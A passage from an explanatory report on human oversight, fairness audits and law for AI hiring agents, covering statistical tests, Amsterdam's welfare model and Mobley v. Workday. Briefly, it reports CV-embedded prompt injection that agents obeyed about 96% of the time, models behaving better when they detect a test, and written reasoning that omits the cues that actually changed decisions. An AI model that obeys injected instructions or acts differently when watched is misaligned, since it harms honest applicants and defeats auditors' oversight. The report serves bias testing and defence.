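Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without much thought. People given discretion can add their own biases. "Meaningful" involvement usually requires that reviewers understand the algorithm and don't rely on it too much, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training.

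In a 2016 case that Green discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. There is no reason to use the score if it can't affect the sentence, and if it can, a judge's discretion is poor protection against its errors.

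Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the people who had used the system. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose the system were more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

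Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before such systems are used.

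Green's view of reviewers now looks somewhat too pessimistic. In the later child-protection trial, teams with a risk score made better decisions, and their extra information seems to have corrected some of the score's bias. This strengthens the case for testing, because if review works in one setting and fails in another, an institution can't assume that its own reviewers will succeed. A researcher in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI in schools, where the value of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

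Public approval is harder to apply to a private employer, which doesn't answer to voters. An employer could still write the justification, test its reviewers and show the results to staff representatives or an outside auditor.

### What people provide besides correcting bias

People are worth involving even if they correct little bias, because they can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when setting the algorithm's rules. Green accepts that such individual judgement matters and doesn't propose removing people from decisions. In the Dutch benefits affair, thousands of parents qualified for compensation only after officials had heard their accounts.

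People can also be held to account, but only for what they control. A recruiter with one minute per file shouldn't take the blame for a cut-off that someone else chose. The person who approved the agent and its rules is better placed to answer for the pattern of its decisions.

The case for human involvement is strongest in appeals, where a person can hear new facts and correct a mistake even if the agent treats every group alike. This works only if applicants know how to appeal, the company still has the file, and the person who reads it can change the result.

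## What fairness checks should an agent pass before it may act?

Before an agent may reject anyone, the company should show that the whole system treats matched applicants alike, and that its test would have found a bias large enough to matter. It should then run the agent on real applications without acting on the results, release it in stages and keep testing. Passing these checks makes discrimination less likely but doesn't rule it out. Amsterdam carried out many of them on a welfare-fraud model and still had to abandon it after a live trial.

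### Decide in advance what counts as failing

The company starts by writing down the action, the groups it could harm and the measure of fairness. For the hiring agent, the action is sending a rejection. The groups include men and women, ethnic groups and age groups. They should also include people a name-based test would miss, such as parents returning from a career break.

Choosing the fairness measure is harder, because selecting groups at equal rates can conflict with treating equally qualified people equally. Kaya and Bogers based their choice on interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives. Their measure can compare selection rates among qualified candidates only, such as everyone who holds an electrician's certificate.

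The company also needs to set a limit before it sees the results, for example a maximum gap of two percentage points between equally qualified men and women. Otherwise, it can always choose a limit that the agent passes.

The limit determines how large the test must be. In a matched-pair audit with yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs that get different answers contribute to the gap. If *s* is the share of such pairs and *g* is the gap to detect, the number of pairs needed is roughly

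*n* = 7.84 × *s* / *g*²

The 7.84 allows for false alarms and missed gaps, as in the earlier sample-size calculation. If 6% of pairs get different answers, detecting a two-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.0004 = 1,176 pairs. Detecting a one-point gap takes four times as many.

### Test the whole agent

An audit of the bare model can miss a bias that the company's own instructions bring out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or sex. When a bare prompt included any of four warnings against discrimination, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero on average.

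The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, such as the one on Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 percentage points to 11, even with the warnings still in place. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and the smaller gaps between the sexes favoured women.

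The bias was hard to predict from the prompt. It disappeared in the commercial models when they had to reason in writing before answering, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the bias.

These gaps are several times larger than most in the 2026 audits, which tested newer models but mostly with much less detailed prompts. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, so even their version was only partly realistic. The test should therefore use the hiring agent's actual prompt, job description, tools and cut-off.

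Checking an agent for bias requires counting its decisions, because its written reasons can leave out what influenced them. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the sign of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Roy and colleagues likewise argue that an organisation should approve a configured system, including its prompts, permissions and form of decision, instead of a model. They compared six forms of decision, including yes-or-no answers, scores and rankings, and found that scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. A company should also check that its agent responds to qualifications, because an agent that gave everyone the same score would pass any test based on names. The company can remove a required qualification from a CV and see whether the score falls.

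Applicants can also hide instructions to the AI in their CVs. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards, but less than 6% of the time when the prompt clearly separated the CV's text from the company's rules. An agent that obeys them gives interviews to applicants who know the trick instead of those who don't.

The test can create a false gap if the groups have different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the hiring audit, Black-named candidates seemed to do 0.32 points worse. But those candidates had weaker applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared similar applications.

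### How large a difference can chance produce?

If you roll two dice, the numbers differ by 1.9 on average, but if you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by an average of 4.1. The dice are identical, but more rolls give more chances of an extreme number, and an extra roll can widen the gap but never narrow it.

An auditor can make the same mistake when estimating the noise floor. Suppose a model's scores for one CV vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the company submits the CV twice under the same name, the two scores will differ by 4.5 points on average. If it submits the CV under six names from six groups, the highest and lowest scores will be 10.1 points apart on average, even if names have no effect on the scores. This gap is 2.25 times the first and could easily look like bias.

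Morla and colleagues proved that this happens whatever the shape of the random variation. For scores that follow a normal curve, the expected spread is a known constant times the standard deviation.

| Number of groups | Constant | Expected spread if the standard deviation is 4 points | Compared with two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.693 | 6.8 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.059 | 8.2 | 1.82 |
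| 6 | 2.534 | 10.1 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 12.3 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model says yes at random with probability *π*, the chance that *k* answers are not all the same is

1 − *π*ᵏ − (1 − *π*)ᵏ

If each answer has a 10% chance of being yes, two answers will differ 18% of the time, but six will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake themselves. An early draft of their paper reported a spread 2.4 times the noise floor and treated it as substantial bias, although chance alone would give a ratio of about 2.25. In their final data, 32 of 40 results were above the floor under the wrong comparison, but only 10 were under the right one. They attribute those 10 to near-identical repeated answers, which leave a noise floor close to zero and make the ratio meaningless.

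One correction is to build the noise floor from six repeated scores instead of two. A randomization test avoids the noise floor altogether. For the hiring agent, it works like this:

1. Score each CV under all six names.
2. Average each group's scores over all the CVs, and record the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
3. Shuffle the six group labels at random within each CV, and calculate the gap again.
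4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

If the names make no difference, the real labels are equivalent to a random shuffle, so their gap should not be unusually large. If 300 of 10,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the probability of such a result without bias is (300 + 1) / (10,000 + 1), or about 3%. Labels are shuffled only within each CV because some CVs are stronger than others.

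The test must use the gap between group averages, not the spread of scores for each CV. Shuffling the group labels doesn't change a CV's highest or lowest score, so every shuffle would give the same spread and the test could never detect a difference between groups.

### Check that the test can find a bias

When a test finds no bias, the company can't tell whether the agent is fair or the test is too weak. It can check the test by planting a bias of known size. Morla and colleagues replaced the model with a stand-in that took 25 points off the score of every candidate with a Black-female-coded name, and confirmed that their software detected the bias. They also used a stand-in that ignored names, and required the software to report a difference of exactly zero.

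Detecting a planted 25-point penalty shows that the software works, but not that it can detect differences as small as the real ones, which were 1.4 to 2.7 points. Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller biases in their triage rankings. When they moved a group by 0.50 places, the audit estimated 0.48. When they moved it by 0.10 places, the audit estimated 0.08, with a range of −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not rule out zero. The audit reliably detected planted differences of 0.25 places or more, but the bias in dispute was 0.067.

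The hiring company should therefore add a bias as small as the one it wants to rule out to a copy of the results, then rerun the analysis to see whether the test detects it. For example, it could subtract two points from every woman's score. If the test misses the penalty in more than a fifth of such trials, the test needs more CVs or more repeated scores.

Morla and colleagues' simulations suggest that with 24 CVs, each scored twice under each of six names, their test would detect a penalty of half a standard deviation against one group (2 points if the standard deviation is 4) 66% of the time. With 36 CVs scored three times, it would detect that penalty 97% of the time. Testing scores takes far fewer cases than testing yes-or-no decisions because a small penalty lowers every score but changes few decisions.

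The larger test takes 36 × 3 × 6 = 648 requests. In August 2026, 1,080 such requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $2.20. A full agent that searches files and uses tools would cost more to test, but that isn't a good reason to keep the audit small.

### Run the agent on real cases without effect

Next, the agent processes real applications while recruiters decide them as before, without seeing its results. The company can then compare the selection rates the agent would have produced. Real applications contain clues that a name-based audit leaves out. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges even when the CVs had no names.

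This trial run also reduces the risk that a model behaves better because it detects a test, as the models did with Vohra and Ravikiran's most obvious comparisons. It works only if nothing in the prompt reveals that the decisions won't take effect.

Error rates take more work to measure because recruiters first have to judge a sample of the people the agent would invite and the people it would reject, without knowing which are which. The company can then calculate what share of suitable women and what share of suitable men the agent would reject. These rates will be misleading if the recruiters' judgements are biased.

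### When the company does not know applicants' groups

A company can make these comparisons only if it knows who belongs to which group. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. They took about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender and assigned each name the gender most often stated for it. In tests, the method labeled 94.5% of people, and about 99% of those labels were right.

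Coverage seems to have been lower in practice, since about 23% of CVs in the full database still had no label. The method can't label people who leave their name blank or whose name isn't in the reference list. If immigrants' names are more often absent from the list, the audit will miss many of the people it should protect.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and a share *e* of each group gets the wrong label regardless of how the agent treats them, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A true gap of 3.2 percentage points would be measured as 3.1 with 1% of labels wrong, and as 2.2 with 15% wrong. Names are a less reliable guide to race than to gender, so this problem is likely to be worse in an audit of racial bias.

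A system with two labels also misclassifies people who are neither men nor women, and Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that such limited options can be harmful. The company should use inferred labels only to calculate group totals, and keep them away from the agent and the recruiters. A better source of gender data is a voluntary question on a separate form that the people making decisions never see. The company can also use the answers to check the inferred labels.

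### Release the agent in stages

An agent that passes the trial run could begin by sending rejections for one type of job, while recruiters handle a random share of the applications as before. If the mix of applicants changes, the company can still compare the agent's results with the recruiters'. The company extends the release only if the gap stays within its limit.

The company will want to check the results every week, but each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the company used a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and ran it weekly on all the data so far, a perfectly fair agent would have about a 32% chance of failing at least once in a year.

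Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who suspects that the agent favours men. She starts with $1, and applicants arrive in pairs, a man and a woman with the same key qualifications. Before each pair, she stakes a fraction *λ* of her money on the man. Let *m* be 1 if the man gets an invitation and 0 if he doesn't, and let *w* be the same for the woman. After each pair,

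new money = old money × (1 + *λ*(*m* − *w*))

If she bets 20% of her money, she gains that amount when only the man is invited, loses it when only the woman is, and breaks even when both get the same answer.

If the agent is fair, the bettor can't expect to make money, however she bets and whenever she stops. A theorem called Ville's inequality also implies that the chance of her $1 ever becoming $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the results after every pair and halt the agent if she reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm overall.

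Suppose the agent invites 11.6% of men and 8.4% of equally qualified women, using a fixed cut-off so that one person's result doesn't affect another's. If the gambler's money grew at its typical rate, it would reach $20 after about 1,070 pairs. In the actual method, the size and direction of each stake depend on the results so far, so the company doesn't have to guess which group the agent favours. However, detecting the bias takes somewhat longer.

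The company may also want to ignore very small gaps. Chugg and colleagues do this with two gamblers, one betting on each group, who win only if the gap exceeds the allowed amount. The company halts the agent when either gambler has 40 times her starting money. With an allowance of one percentage point, halting the agent would take about 2,700 pairs in the same example.

The researchers compared their betting method with ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was sometimes faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. A stricter threshold for each new test reduced the false alarms but usually took longer than betting to find a real bias. Betting also detected the change when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. But a bias that appears only briefly may never trigger the alarm.

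The company has to decide who can halt the agent and who will handle the applications if that happens. Otherwise, people may keep the agent running after an alarm because they have no other way to get through the work.

### What to do when the agent fails

How to fix the gap depends on its cause. To find it, the company can remove one criterion at a time and rerun the audit. If the gap disappears when the agent ignores career breaks, the company should check whether such breaks predict anything about the job. Lowering the cut-off usually brings the selection-rate ratio closer to 1 but requires more interviews. The company can also try a different model.

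Telling the agent not to discriminate is the easiest fix, but Karvonen and Marks found it unreliable. They got much better results by changing the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it turns text into. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to race or sex. The researchers took otherwise similar texts about white and Black people, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for sex the same way.

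Whenever the model reads an application, the edit moves its activations to the midpoint along each direction. If *v* is the list of activations, *u* the direction and *b* the midpoint, the new list is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose texts about white people average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 2. The edit sets the value to 3 for every text, so later steps in the model can't use that difference.

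The edit reduced the gaps in four open-weight models to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the bias based on colleges, although the researchers had found the directions in invented texts that didn't rely on colleges. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits removed only about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed. The different results are a reason for a company to test such an edit on its own agent before relying on it. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so a company usually can't apply it to a commercial model it uses over the internet. It also wouldn't stop an agent from marking down career breaks, which can disadvantage women even if the model has no information about who is a woman.

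After any repair, the company needs to test the agent on new cases. If it keeps adjusting the agent until the agent passes on the same CVs, it may only have tuned the agent to those CVs.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers had done themselves. Investigators could demand applicants' bank statements or visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find more problems, without bias against vulnerable groups.

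Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions the city took with its welfare model. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

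A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. The council argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A bias test cannot resolve that objection, because the objection is about whether the city should use such a model at all.

The city then ran the model on recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

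Whether the model looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. The table uses figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

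The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When such rates differ, no useful model can satisfy all four measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

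To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often. But the gap between full-time parents and other people grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

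From June to August 2023, the retrained model screened every new application, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city had stated in its entry in the national algorithm register on Overheid.nl that it would judge after the pilot whether the method was better for residents. In late November 2023, it announced that it was shelving the project.

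The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will greatly overestimate how many people need investigating, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The retraining may have overcorrected for one set of applications, and chance may have contributed, since some groups had fairly few people in three months of applications.

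Amsterdam deserves credit for stopping, especially since Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups too often. But the pilot could have been safer. Because the model replaced the caseworkers completely, the city had no current caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. If the city had first used the model on a small random share of applications, it would have had that comparison, and the model would have wrongly flagged fewer people.

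### Small groups and changing models

Some groups submit too few real applications for a company to test reliably for bias against them. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 applicants have a certain disability, and the agent invites 10% of everyone else. Comparing selection rates would reliably detect bias only if the group's rate fell below about 5%. The company can combine data from several hiring rounds, but the bias may harm applicants in the meantime. Matched-pair audits help because the company can create as many test CVs as it needs, as long as it can signal group membership realistically.

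Approval also has to lapse when the agent changes. A new model, prompt or job description can bring back a bias, as adding a company description did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The company using the agent may not know that the model has changed. In some of their records, Morla and colleagues could give only the tier of the commercial model they used, because the software didn't report the exact version.

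A company can guard against this by keeping a private set of test CVs and running it regularly, even when nothing seems to have changed. Some answers will differ between runs even if the model is the same. When Morla and colleagues sent three identical requests to a model with its randomness setting at zero, they got two different decisions. The company should therefore look for changes in the gap between groups rather than in individual answers.

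## What does the law require of human review and bias testing?

As of December 2026, most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, and some also require that person to be competent. Few require a company to measure whether its system treats groups differently, and even New York City requires a yearly audit without setting a pass mark. The EU has postponed its most detailed rules on human oversight until December 2027. In the meantime, ordinary discrimination law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

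### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A rejection that the hiring agent decides on and emails by itself is a clear example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

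The word "solely" is difficult because a company could have a recruiter approve every score and say that a person made the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities reject such token involvement. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. The bank makes the final decision, so SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. People are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision works, but the bank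 may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the judgment also treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. If recruiters reject nearly everyone the hiring agent scores below its cut-off, the score may already count as the decision, even though a recruiter clicks the button to reject each candidate. The court did not say what percentage counts as "strongly", and a case where one company both produces and uses the score could be decided differently.

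Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 as part of a wider package. Member states agreed on their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations with the Parliament had not yet begun (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies until those negotiations finish.

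### The AI Act's oversight rules start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications, score people's credit or assess their benefit claims as high-risk. The amended text, on the European Commission's official page *Article 14*, requires the company that develops such a system (the provider) to enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The safeguards have to match the system's autonomy, so an agent that sends rejections should need stronger ones than a tool that only ranks CVs.

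Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs could help an employer compare selection rates.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for hiring systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

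| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, benefits and other listed uses | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| Other existing systems | Only after a significant design change |

The rule in the last row could exempt many agents. If an employer starts using a hiring agent before December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply unless the agent's design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

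One reason for the delay is that companies still lack technical standards explaining how to comply. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time because the amendments didn't fix this.

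One amendment already helps with bias testing. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, which makes it hard for an employer to check how its agent treats different groups. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and if they follow set safeguards. It specifically mentions feedback loops. But for deployers, the article only permits this use and expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

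### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Article 14 seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Laux and Ruschemeier object that it names only the provider as responsible for making reviewers aware of automation bias, while many of the causes lie with the deployer. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a customer from giving one recruiter 9,000 rejections to approve.

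Article 26 partly answers the objection by requiring deployers to provide training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers also have to deal with automation bias as far as they control its causes. Their reading is reasonable, but a court might not accept it because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. A regulator can rarely show from a single decision that a reviewer trusted the machine too much, since the reviewer may simply have agreed with it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could instead examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps. An average of 1.2 seconds per case, the figure reported for Cigna, would be strong evidence of overreliance.

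The Act also doesn't state how much unequal treatment is too much. Suppose a provider promises to meet the four-fifths rule, and its system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 0.75 rather than the required 0.8. The reviewer may still think the result is fair, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the reviewer should apply EU discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on fixed statistical limits, so the reviewer has no set number to check the result against.

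They also see a loophole. A provider can declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment, even though automation bias could let the system determine the outcome. The loophole is narrower for hiring, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and an agent that scores applicants profiles them.

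A company could comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if its reviewers almost always follow the system's score. The AI Act requires reviewers to be trained and able to overrule the system, but under the SCHUFA judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how heavily the final decision relies on the score.

### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

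The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies can now make most such decisions without one of the EU's three justifications. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

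The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A recruiter who approves a list of scores would therefore be in a weaker position than one who reads the applications first. Failing the test has smaller consequences than in the EU, because a British employer usually has to provide the safeguards rather than stop automating.

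### The US federal government steps back

US employers can break discrimination law without intending to discriminate. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that excludes one group much more often than another can be unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary. This doctrine matters for AI because a model has no intent that a plaintiff could prove.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memo that federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main statute against employment discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Attorneys general from 14 states replied on September 17 that the disparate-impact doctrine remains valid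 and that they will enforce it.

The memo can change what federal agencies do, but it can't repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, and so can states under their own laws. The practical loss is investigation by federal agencies, which can examine an employer's records before anyone sues, while an applicant usually sees only their own rejection.

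### What the states and New York City require

California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer did, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

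California's privacy regulations will apply to automated employment decisions from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define human involvement more precisely than UK or EU law. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, these rules don't apply. Otherwise, the employer must give notice, explain how it uses the system, and in some cases let people opt out.

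A separate California bill, SB 947, would ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. Someone would have to check the decision against other evidence, such as the worker's output or a manager's evaluation. The bill passed the legislature in August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, had until September 30 to act. On October 1, Mills still listed it as awaiting a signature, so its outcome is unconfirmed. If it became law, it would not take effect until July 2027 and would not cover hiring.

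Part of Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. Employers there can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Employers must start giving fuller notice about their tools in October 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect on employment decisions.

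Colorado's requirements are less clear. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and then replaced it with SB 26-189, signed on May 14. Mills reports that Colorado law requires "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but that was the standard in the 2024 act, and the article also treats that act as having taken effect on its original start date. Employers should check the text of SB 26-189 before relying on Mills's description.

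New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a measured result. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion has had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity. An employer can report that its tool selects one group at half the rate of another and keep using it, although that figure could help someone who sues. The audit does not cover age or disability.

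The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human conclusions. An employer can decide that a recruiter's judgement counts for more than the tool and skip the audit, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true.

In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also misrouted complaints. Mills reports that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts separately, so 100 days could cost up to $149,000, which is a serious sum for a small employer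 but not for a large one.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the most important US case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued a software company, Workday, rather than an employer. Many large companies use Workday's software to handle job applications. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Mobley, who sued in 2023, alleges that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

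Workday didn't employ Mobley or advertise the jobs, so his lawyers needed a legal basis for holding it liable. US discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. An agent here means a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, not an AI agent. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they let it decide whom to reject, and that it should be liable for how it decided.

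In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco accepted that theory as legally possible. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet, which only applies the filter an employer chooses. As Mobley described it, the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin dismissed two other arguments, that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

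In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one case. The approval was preliminary and used a lenient standard. Workday had argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications and in the employers they applied to. Lin answered that they shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage.

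According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. Recruiters also use the software to record their own decisions, so AI did not necessarily reject all of them. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action.

On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims in the wider case. As Sellers reports, the ruling covered several points:

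- California's discrimination law could apply even when the applicant and the job are in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters.
- Mobley's side could pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.
- A claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds, while those covering Black applicants, women and people over 40 continued.

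Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Looking only at qualifications wouldn't settle a disparate-impact claim, because a system can ignore age and disability and still mark people down for career gaps. The test results could matter much more, if they cover the applicants in the case.

According to Mills, Workday asked the court on November 10 to break up the collective action, and a hearing is set for March 9, 2027. If Lin agrees, the people who joined would have to sue separately. That could make bias much harder to prove, because one applicant's rejections are weak evidence of a pattern and few people could afford the statistical experts, but it would not decide whether the software is biased. Workday's argument still has some merit, because the pymetrics data showed that one vendor's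 models can treat the same person differently from job to job, so a single average may not describe what happened to all 15,000.

The rulings so far establish that a vendor can be sued on this theory, but no one has proved at trial that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

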